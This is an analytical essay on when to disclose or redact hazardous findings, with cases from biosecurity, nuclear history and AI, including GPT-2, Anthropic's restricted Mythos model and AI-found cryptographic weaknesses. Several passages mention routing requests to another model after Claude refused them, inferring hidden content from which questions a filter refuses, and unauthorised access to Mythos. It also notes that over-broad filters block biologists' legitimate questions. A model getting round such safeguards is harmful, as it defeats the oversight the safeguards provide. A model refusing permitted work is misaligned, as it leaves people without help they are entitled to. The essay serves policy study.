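Lewis and colleagues propose a framework that applies long before a journal decides whether to publish. They advise scientists to predict which work is likely to generate hazardous information before they do it, and then to ask how much that information would help defenders and attackers. If scientists disclose it, they should do so in the way that disadvantages attackers most. They add that information is especially dangerous when it replaces another resource an attacker lacks, and that a fact can become more dangerous as the relevant technology gets cheaper. They think uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more careful, because underestimating the hazard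 is worse than overestimating it.

These are good questions, but there is no guidance on how to weigh them against each other, so careful people can still reach opposite answers. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a case from 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mice made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. Some people thought the result should not have been published because of what it implied about smallpox. The Australian government favoured publication, partly because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Later researchers credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

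The argument about unwitting scientists came up again in December 2024, when 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life consistently uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody had made one, and the researchers thought it would take at least a decade. They feared it could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and asked funders not to support attempts to make it.

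The authors discussed the risks of publishing among themselves before going public. Publishing would mean describing a possible catastrophe to anyone who wanted to cause one. But the people moving towards a mirror cell were scientists with harmless aims, who could not avoid a danger they had never heard of. One of the authors, Kate Adamala, had been among them. The authors also published their analysis, in a technical report of about 300 pages, so that people outside the group could look for mistakes in it.

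Timing also strengthened the case for warning publicly about mirror bacteria. In Bakerlee and Alexanian's example, releasing a weapon design ten years early adds ten years of danger. Warning about mirror bacteria years early adds almost no danger during those years, because no attacker could build one yet. An attacker would probably have to wait for legitimate laboratories to develop the parts, so persuading those laboratories to stop would also stop the attacker. A warning about botulinum toxin cannot prevent its development, because the toxin already exists.

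The response so far has been meetings, recommendations and some restraint. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. The Pandora Report (2026) covered a panel on mirror life at a global health security conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026. The panellists said that no one was actively trying to create a mirror organism, but that researchers were still working on components such as mirror ribosomes, which would build mirror proteins. Eighteen months after the warning, the panellists were still asking for international norms.

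The restraint is weak evidence that the warning worked, because hardly anyone was close to making a mirror organism in 2024. The idea also seems to have spread only modestly. Dara Russell, the doctoral student in biodefence who wrote the account, had never come across the subject before the conference. If a specialist in training could miss it for a year and a half, the warning had not made mirror bacteria widely feared, though a reader looking for ways to cause a catastrophe might have searched harder. Nobody has reported any attempt at misuse, but none would be expected because mirror organisms do not exist.

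### AI-designed proteins and a gap in DNA screening

In October 2025, a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues in *Science* described a real weakness in the software that companies making DNA to order use to check for dangerous requests. The software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. The researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern into tens of thousands of variants, and found that the software missed many of them. They made none of the variants, so they did not know how many would have functioned.

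The researchers told the software's suppliers privately and worked with them on improvements before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers then described the gap publicly in the paper, but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who is asking and why before granting access. *Science* accepted this arrangement, a form of tiered disclosure that the editors had lacked in 2012.

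Few people objected outright, probably because the arrangement already controlled the technical detail, which was the usual concern. Those worried about attention had more reason to object, since any reader could learn that AI design might get a dangerous order past a check. By then, however, the suppliers had had time to act. DNA companies that had not taken part also learned of the problem from the public account, and legislators gained a concrete reason to care about screening.

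Because the weakness was in software, the researchers could send out a fix and measure how well it worked. But the fix helps only where companies screen their orders. As the June 2026 open letter made clear, American law still did not require screening, so an attacker who read the paper could look for a manufacturer that did not do it. The researchers could not fix this gap in the law privately, and only public pressure was likely to change it.

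A much cruder disclosure about screening came in 2006, when journalists ordered fragments of a viral genome and wrote about it. Bakerlee and Alexanian were unsure whether the journalists did more good than harm, but guessed "probably yes". The journalists had no patch to offer. If their disclosure was worthwhile, the case for the 2025 one is considerably stronger, because it gave defenders a patch and gave attackers fewer details.

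### What did defenders need to know?

In most of these cases, a general warning would have produced much of the benefit. A dairy can lock its tanks after reading an op-ed, and a funder can refuse to pay for mirror cells without reading a 300-page report. Osterholm made the same argument about bird flu. This is encouraging for AI thresholds, which also describe dangers only in general terms.

But someone has to check that the warning is right, which requires details. The Academy learned about the improved pasteurisation because officials were arguing over a specific model. The bird flu board changed its view of the danger after seeing fuller data. When scientists withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin in 2013, few groups could work on it, and others didn't show until 2016 that an existing antitoxin was effective after all. A vague warning is easy to publish, but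 it can keep people frightened of something that a closer look would have ruled out.

Who can act on a warning also matters. Mirror bacteria and DNA screening each had a small, identifiable group who could reduce the danger directly. In the milk case, thousands of farms and dairies followed voluntary guidelines, and some responded with a measure that might have caused more deaths than it prevented. With horsepox, the people best able to respond were DNA manufacturers and legislators, and eight years later the signatories of the open letter were still asking for a law.

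### Why the lack of an attack settles so little

None of the five disputes has led to a publicly known attack, so people who favoured publication can fairly say that the worst predictions have not come true. Simonson warned of "very serious health and national security consequences", and 21 years later there is no sign of them.

Such attacks would be rare with or without the paper, though, so 21 years without one is weak evidence against even a serious increase in risk. Suppose the chance of a botulinum attack on milk was 0.1% a year without the paper, and the paper raised it fivefold, to 0.5%. The chance of seeing no attack in 21 years would be about 98% without the paper and 90% with it. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the paper had this effect or had none would, after 21 years without an attack, still put the chance that it had the effect at about 48%.

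At the Kuala Lumpur conference, panellists on deliberate threats stressed that investigators may have failed to detect attacks, particularly among outbreaks of unknown origin. That caution is fair, but it is a poor reason to believe that any particular attack happened. Abandoned and failed projects are even harder to see, as al-Qaeda's would have been without the computers from Kabul.

The lack of recorded harm is equally poor evidence for those who defended publication. The absence of poisonings doesn't show that heating milk for longer worked, because there were none before dairies did so. Lewis and colleagues also warn that some of the harm may come later, when many more people can use a result that only an expert laboratory could use in 2018. Making DNA is getting cheaper, and AI models can now explain steps that once took years to learn. A paper that was safe to publish when few people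 could follow it will still be available when many more can.

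## Does a visible redaction point to what it hides?

Bostrom argues that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and work harder to understand it. A visible redaction, such as a blacked-out paragraph or a note that some data has been withheld, shows readers that something is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic made this kind of redaction in December 2026, when they announced that they had found weaknesses in encryption and restricted access to the details.

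How much a reader can infer from a redaction depends largely on whether the same author also redacts harmless material. Economists worked out this logic while studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

### Why silence can give the answer away

Suppose five sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5. Each can prove the quality at no cost, and buyers have no other way to judge it. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, which is 3, so the sellers with a 4 and a 5 provide proof. The average among the silent sellers is now 2, so the seller with a 3 provides proof too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 does the same. Only the seller with a 1 is still silent, and buyers can infer the quality from the silence.

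Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It requires that buyers can check the sellers' claims, that disclosure is free, and that everyone knows the sellers have the information. Under the same conditions, if a laboratory publishes every harmless result and withholds every dangerous one, readers can infer that a withheld result is dangerous, just as buyers infer that a silent seller is hiding poor quality.

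Silence is often harder to interpret in practice. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a study of restaurant hygiene ratings in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their scores, while those rated somewhat lower did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A diner who assumed silence meant a dirty kitchen would have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants.

Silence is also ambiguous because the silent party may have nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors cannot be sure that a manager has a forecast, so they may mistake a silent manager with bad news for one with no news.

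For example, a laboratory might test half of its AI models for some danger, get an alarming result in 10% of the tests, and publish only the reassuring results. Before any announcement, there is a 5% chance that a given model has an alarming result. If the laboratory stays silent about that model, the chance rises only to about 9%, because most silent cases are models that it never tested. If readers knew that the laboratory tested every model, they could be certain that silence meant an alarming result.

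A black bar removes the protection Dye described, because it proves there was something to report. To keep that protection, the laboratory would have to leave no mark. But then the people who could have used the information wouldn't know to ask for it.

### How many harmless results would have to disappear?

A laboratory can make its visible redactions ambiguous by redacting some harmless results too. Suppose it redacts every alarming result and a share *r* of the harmless ones. If a share *p* of all results is alarming, the chance that a redaction hides an alarming result is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

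| Share of harmless results redacted | Redacted results per 100 | Chance that a redaction hides an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 19 | 53% |
| 20% | 28 | 36% |
| 50% | 55 | 18% |
| All | 100 | 10% |

The first few harmless redactions make the most difference. Withholding nine harmless results nearly halves the reader's confidence that a redacted result is dangerous. Once the laboratory has withheld 45 harmless results, withholding the other 45 lowers that confidence only from 18% to 10%. At that point the redactions reveal nothing, but the laboratory no longer publishes any results.

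Redacting a harmless result also deprives other researchers of something they could have used. And even if 20% of the harmless results are redacted, an attacker can narrow the original 100 results to 28 that include all ten alarming ones. How much that helps depends on how long each lead takes to check. The 18 false leads are a serious obstacle if each takes a year of laboratory work, but a nuisance if an AI model can assess one in an afternoon.

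The calculation also assumes that all redactions look alike. If the harmless ones are in budget tables and the alarming ones are in a chapter on toxins, a reader can tell them apart. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to withhold harmless results about toxins as well, and those are probably the results that people working on antidotes most want.

### Guards outside one building

Defenders of physical targets face a similar problem, because an attacker can often see what they protect. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), the political scientist Robert Powell modelled a defender who must spend money before an attacker chooses where to strike. According to the summary in *Choosing what to protect*, the model has two sites, and only the defender knows how vulnerable one of them is. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from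 an attack there, but may also make an attack more likely by revealing the weakness.

An example much cruder than Powell's model shows the trade-off. An attacker knows that one of two buildings is weak but doesn't know which. An attack on the weak building would succeed 60% of the time, and an attack on the other 30%. If the attacker picks at random, the overall chance of success is 45%. The defender then puts extra guards outside the weak building, which cuts the chance of success there to 50%. The attacker infers from the guards that this is the weak building and attacks it. The overall chance of success rises from 45% to 50%, even though the weak building is safer than before.

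Splitting the guards evenly might reduce the chances to 55% and 28%. The attacker would still have to guess, and the overall chance would fall to 41.5%. Powell reaches a similar conclusion when extra money does no more good at a weak site than at a strong one. The need for secrecy then generally outweighs the need to protect the weak site, so the defender spends the same way whatever it knows.

The conclusion can change if weak sites are easier to improve. If the guards could cut the chance of success at the weak building to 20%, the attacker would do better at the other one, where the chance is 30%. The guards would still give away the secret, but it would no longer be useful.

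A redaction is most like these effective guards when readers cannot reconstruct what it hides. Knowing that a paper omits a long genetic sequence does not help anyone write the sequence. A general idea is much harder to protect, because an expert may be able to guess it from the surrounding text. In Bostrom's terms, redaction works much better for data hazards than for idea hazards.

Filters on AI models have the same problem. If a model refused only the questions that mattered for building a weapon, a patient user could learn something about the weapon from which questions it refused. Broader filters make this harder by also blocking harmless questions, but then the biologists who ask those questions don't get answers.

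### The physicist who noticed the missing papers

The best-known case of someone correctly inferring a secret from silence is that of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force technician, he looked through Western physics journals and found that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that other countries were working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

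He was right about the cause. The physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and in 1940 a committee under Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to hold back sensitive papers. Russian histories date the silence slightly differently. *Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013) dates the disappearance of open papers on uranium to the middle of 1940, while *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) puts the disappearance of atomic papers at the end of that year.

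Whether Flyorov's discovery had any effect on Soviet policy is much less certain. He had already argued for a bomb programme at a seminar in Kazan in December 1941. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he also sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb, and turned to Stalin when Kurchatov did not reply. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter, but another letter reached Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science, and in June 1942 a commission recalled Flyorov and other physicists from the army.

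Soviet leaders also had far better evidence than the missing papers. Soviet intelligence obtained a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. Holloway says in *David Holloway’s Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 but nobody acted on it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

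The Soviet bomb project remained small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to make it an urgent priority. Holloway estimates that at most about 1,000 people were working on it in early 1945. By 1951 there were more than 600,000. The demonstration that a bomb worked influenced the project far more than the disappearance of fission research from journals.

The silence probably also kept useful information from Soviet physicists. Before it began, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in England, had published a paper on calculating how much material a chain reaction would need, though he later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Two of Flyorov's colleagues relied on the paper for their own calculations. More such papers could have helped every physicist who read them, whereas the silence was a clue for someone who already suspected the answer.

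Flyorov could interpret the silence because he knew the field and because its journals had been full of fission papers. Western physicists might have misled him by continuing to publish dull papers on fission, but someone would have had to spend time writing them during the war.

### A sentence missing from the Smyth Report

In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released about 1,000 copies of an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Princeton University Press published a new edition that September, which left out the original's statement that an unexpected problem had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, Washington, from working.

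Three years later, the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. The translators had named the Princeton edition as their main source, but their translation included the deleted sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail, and that the Americans could not hope that readers would miss things.

The translators could have copied the sentence from the British edition of 1945, which still included it, without noticing that Princeton had left it out. That possibility is simpler than the deletion having drawn Soviet attention to the sentence. The translation proves that the deletion failed to keep the sentence from Soviet readers, but not that it made them more interested in the sentence or that anyone building a Soviet reactor benefited.

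Smyth had left out much more than one sentence. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* explains that he concentrated on physics and largely ignored the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, which were the harder part of the work. Few readers, if any, noticed, and some accused him of revealing too much. Even a very large omission can therefore escape attention if nothing marks it. This one left the public with a distorted idea of how the bomb came about, which, according to the magazine, has lasted to this day.

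Even so, the text left in the report was useful. The New York Review of Books lists the report among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between methods.

An AI developer that regretted publishing a threshold could not remove it quietly, because anyone could compare the new version of its safety framework with an archived copy. The deletion would be a visible redaction, and it could draw attention to a sentence that few people had read.

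### A toxin with its sequence withheld

In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health announced that a sample from a sick baby contained the first new type of botulinum toxin found in more than 40 years. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that the researchers were withholding the genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. Science News' *Details of new botulinum toxin withheld* compared the decision to the dispute over the H5N1 papers. This time the researchers had asked for the redaction themselves, and the editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed, according to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014).

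Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu studies, thought the authors should have waited for an antitoxin before publishing. "Why rush now?" he asked in an article by Helen Branswell. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, replied that the finding was important enough that other scientists should know about it at once. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

Fouchier's question is a good one because the announcement revealed more than the redaction did. Anyone who read the news learned that a new form of one of the most poisonous substances known existed and that the available treatments reportedly did not work. They could infer from the missing sequence only that the authors thought it would help someone make the toxin, which a microbiologist could have guessed.

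It is unclear who wanted the sequence withheld. The Associated Press reported that Stephen Arnon, the lead researcher, said the federal government's recommendations "were clear on the potential risks" of publishing it. But a letter to the same journal from George Korch, a US health department official, appears to contradict him. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) refers to dealings over the manuscript that had led to no recommendation to withhold the sequence and no conditions on publication. A reader who assumed that the government had judged the sequence dangerous may therefore have been wrong about who made that judgement.

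The judgement also proved too pessimistic. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, soon called the new type "purported". CIDRAP later reported that researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin had then found the toxin to be less of a threat than its discoverers had believed. It resembled a hybrid of two known types. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise it 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the standard toxins.

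A redaction therefore shows readers what its author believed, which may be mistaken. In the earlier table, a redaction had a 36% chance of hiding an alarming result when the laboratory also withheld 20% of its harmless ones. If only half of the laboratory's alarms were justified, a redaction would have an 18% chance of hiding a real danger. An attacker who trusted the redactions would waste effort on the false alarms, and so would defenders.

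### What the Streisand effect does and doesn't prove

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued to remove an aerial photograph of her house from an online archive of the Californian coast. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture six times, including twice for her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site over the following month. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

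These stories are poor evidence of how often suppression backfires, because people remember them for having backfired. If one attempt in a thousand drew attention and the other 999 went unnoticed, every famous example would still be a failed attempt at suppression. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2013 that Chinese censors were deleting about 13% of social media posts. With so many deletions, few can have made a post famous.

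William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts published some of the best measured evidence in 2018. They studied millions of actions by social media users before and after China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. The block led millions of people to acquire virtual private networks, which can get around censorship. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier. People who had shown no interest in politics began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists.

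Most of these users were trying to keep something they already enjoyed, and curiosity about a secret played little part. A table that a laboratory withholds before publication has no such users, so the Instagram study is weak evidence that withholding it would attract interest. The study is better evidence about the side effects of blocking something popular. An AI filter that stops ordinary biologists from doing routine work may lead them to find ways around it that would also work for dangerous questions. The platform that sent requests to a competitor's model after Claude refused them was one such workaround.

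Access alone does not create interest, however. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for evading censorship. Nearly half of the students did not use them, and free access led students to look for politically sensitive news only after the researchers also encouraged them to visit foreign news sites.

The average person's lack of interest is only partly reassuring, because a visible redaction may matter mainly to a few determined people. Minhui Xue and colleagues studied news stories that Google had removed from searches for particular people's names under Europe's "right to be forgotten". A story would still appear in a search for anyone else it mentioned, so a researcher could try each name and see which one didn't bring it up. The public had mostly ignored these gaps in the search results, but in 2016 Xue's team reported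 that they had identified the people behind the removal of 80 out of 283 stories.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

To stop people from inferring secrets from silence, governments typically give the same answer whatever the truth is. For decades the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1975, the CIA refused to tell the journalist Harriet Phillippi whether it had records of its efforts to discourage reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Americans still call such a refusal a "Glomar response".

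The policy corresponds to the last row of the table, where redactions reveal nothing because the laboratory redacts everything. It works only if officials also refuse to answer when they have nothing to hide. If a spokesman denies false rumours but declines to discuss true ones, people can infer from his refusal that a rumour is true.

This consistency can damage an alliance even when there may be no secret to protect. In 1985 New Zealand, which had adopted an anti-nuclear policy, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether it was carrying nuclear weapons. The ship probably wasn't, but the dispute led the United States to suspend its security guarantee to New Zealand the following year.

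The policy can also shield officials from scrutiny. London's police relied on it when women sued over relationships with undercover officers who had lied about who they were. In 2014 a High Court judge ruled that the police could not keep refusing to confirm the roles of two officers whose identities were already public. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a refusal protects an agent's life or the agency's reputation, because the agency gives the same answer in both cases.

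### Saying nothing about a secret that is already out

Leaks create a different problem, because the information is public but readers don't know whether it is accurate. The US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tells people with access to its secrets not to comment on classified information that appears in public. Their denials or corrections would help readers tell which parts are true, and even praising an article could confirm it.

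In 1979, the U.S. government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources and interviews and could not be sure that he was right. To get an injunction, the government had to argue that the article contained real secrets, which revealed that he was at least partly right. Without the lawsuit, readers might have dismissed the article as another amateur's theory. The government abandoned the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine published the article in November.

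Silence would have avoided that, but it has drawbacks. False claims go uncorrected, and the best-informed people cannot join the public debate. Secrecy rules can also produce absurd results. After WikiLeaks released American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees without authorisation not to read the classified ones, though anyone else with an internet connection could. The Library of Congress blocked the site on its own computers.

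AI developers would struggle to adopt either policy for their main thresholds because they have spent years telling readers plainly whether their models reached them. If Anthropic's next system card did not say whether the model had reached CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, readers would probably reason as Flyorov did. To make silence ambiguous again, Anthropic would have to withhold the answer for several models in a row, including harmless ones, which would also deprive customers, legislators and outside researchers of that information. Anthropic could more easily stay silent about which agents or laboratory steps it had tested, provided it did so every time, even when the results were reassuring.

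## What happened when AI developers announced a danger and withheld the details?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version, saying it feared malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller model. Newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers complained that they could not check OpenAI's claims, and some suspected it of seeking publicity.

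OpenAI released larger versions of the model in May and August and the full version in November. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. That month two young computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish one too, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

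OpenAI's paper had described the design, so copying the model took money and patience more than new ideas. The controversy gave people a reason to try, partly to show that withholding the model would not stop anyone. Spammers could use a copy released for that reason as easily as any other.

OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. Irene Solaiman and colleagues reported later that year that they had found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no evidence that anyone had done it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI attributed the discussion to media coverage. This is unusually direct evidence that an AI announcement can prompt people to consider misuse, although these people seemed unable to act on the idea. It is weak evidence about governments or professional fraudsters, because they rarely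 plan in public.

### Forty thousand molecules

Fabio Urbina worked for a small American company whose software proposed new drug molecules and avoided toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, he and his colleagues had the software seek out toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be more poisonous. Urbina and three co-authors described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, but they withheld the new molecules and made none of them.

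They admitted they had never seriously considered how someone could misuse their work, and they wanted to alert colleagues who hadn't either. In Bostrom's terms, they released an idea hazard and held back a data hazard. The idea reached general newspapers and, in 2023, a Netflix documentary.

The list of molecules was probably no more dangerous than the idea of generating it. Nobody knew how many of the molecules were stable, possible to make or actually poisonous, and a poisoner already had well-tested agents to choose from. Someone with similar software who heard the idea could produce a new list, but would still need the chemistry, which neither the idea nor the list supplied. No attack using such a molecule is publicly known, but that is weak reassurance, as it is in the disputes over biology.

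### A model for selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use it. Anthropic later wrote that Mythos could break into "almost every piece of software we pointed it at".

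Anthropic described some flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Most of the others still had no fix, and Anthropic withheld them. For some of these, it published a digital fingerprint of its report, a string of characters that would later let it prove what it had known and when. The fingerprint shows readers that something has been withheld but doesn't help them guess what it is.

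The argument for limiting access was that other companies would soon have similar models, and defenders could use the time before then to fix the most important software. But the partners were mostly large organisations. Everyone else learned that their software probably had many vulnerabilities without getting the tool that could find them, and rival developers learned what the next generation of models could do. Some critics also dismissed the announcement as marketing. This complaint about exaggeration is also relevant to attention hazards, because a company that gains from alarm may create more of it than defenders need.

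The security firm AISLE gave small, cheap models the sections of code containing some of the publicised flaws, and reported that several of the models spotted them. AISLE took this as a sign that Mythos was less exceptional than it seemed. The result also illustrates Bostrom's point about search, because a cheap model given roughly the right section of code can do what otherwise takes a much better model working through an entire program. Anthropic avoided giving attackers that help by waiting for the fixes before naming a program.

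Publicity from the announcement quickly attracted people who had no permission to use Mythos. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They apparently wanted to play with new models and had no plans to attack anyone, but criminals might have found the same way in.

Other developers now limit access in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but at first reserve its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers.

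Also in April, The New York Times reported on answers that chatbots had given about biological weapons, and left some out as too dangerous to print. This told readers that the omitted answers were worse than the printed ones. Unlike someone looking at a blacked-out line in an archive, a reader could put a similar question to a chatbot. Unless developers had since stopped the models from answering, the article had directed people to a working source, and the omission protected little. Leaving the answers out was still sensible, since a legislator could understand the problem without them.

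### HAWK, where Anthropic published the attack

Anthropic's researchers next used Mythos on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and shows who sent it. One target was HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

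Mythos needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

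Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method with working code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so criminals had nothing to attack. NIST, the US standards agency, runs its competitions to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a design.

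Outsiders could also check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that verifying an attack like this is extremely easy, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The other result Anthropic published that day, a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, was harder to check. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right.

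Rival laboratories and intelligence agencies did learn from HAWK that a model could find what two years of expert review had missed, for the price of a modest research grant. Anthropic also helped release a set of tests that measure how well other models break ciphers. It ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system that people use, and called for academics, governments and industry to work out an answer.

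### From private talks to a public warning

The systems in question used public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret even if they have never been in contact. Most public-key encryption uses RSA or elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have never proved to be. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, so standards bodies had already prepared replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

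The worry that AI might break public-key encryption sooner was public well before December. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued on 9 September that AI-powered mathematics might do so. By then the companies and the government had been discussing the danger privately for some time.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that those talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

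According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

Rumours then spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA or something equally important. On 30 November, *WIRED* tried to calm these "doomsday rumors" in a post that Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reproduces. *WIRED* explained that Anthropic's forthcoming papers appeared to concern the new standards that will replace today's encryption, not today's encryption itself. The papers, which Anthropic published that day, describe a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the new standards.

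On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption and published guidance on how to do it. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

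Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backed the NSA's call the same day, but advised a "measured approach" for most users. That night eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. In their joint statement on Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They probably withheld the dates because a rival could use them to estimate roughly how good a model had to be to find the weaknesses.

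### What outsiders worked out

The agencies had not named the affected systems, so people started guessing. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning to the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. The inference was natural but wrong, and it could have done harm. Those papers concerned the standards that the NSA wanted people to adopt, so a reader who believed Otto might have put off the upgrade.

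Officials then had to correct the mistake, which meant revealing a little more. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and about other algorithms. He would not say which ones, or whether the threat involved quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic later said the new standards were not affected either. Each denial left attackers fewer algorithms to consider. But defenders needed to know that the replacements were unaffected, and this mattered more than keeping attackers guessing about a set of methods that included some nobody had yet deployed.

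People outside government went further. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said he had been briefed and could not share all the details, but he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Those two families cover nearly all the public-key encryption in use, so his advice identified what defenders should replace while revealing very little to attackers.

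Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, drew a narrower conclusion from the NSA's advisory. He judged that the most common size of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might still work as a stopgap. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned one.

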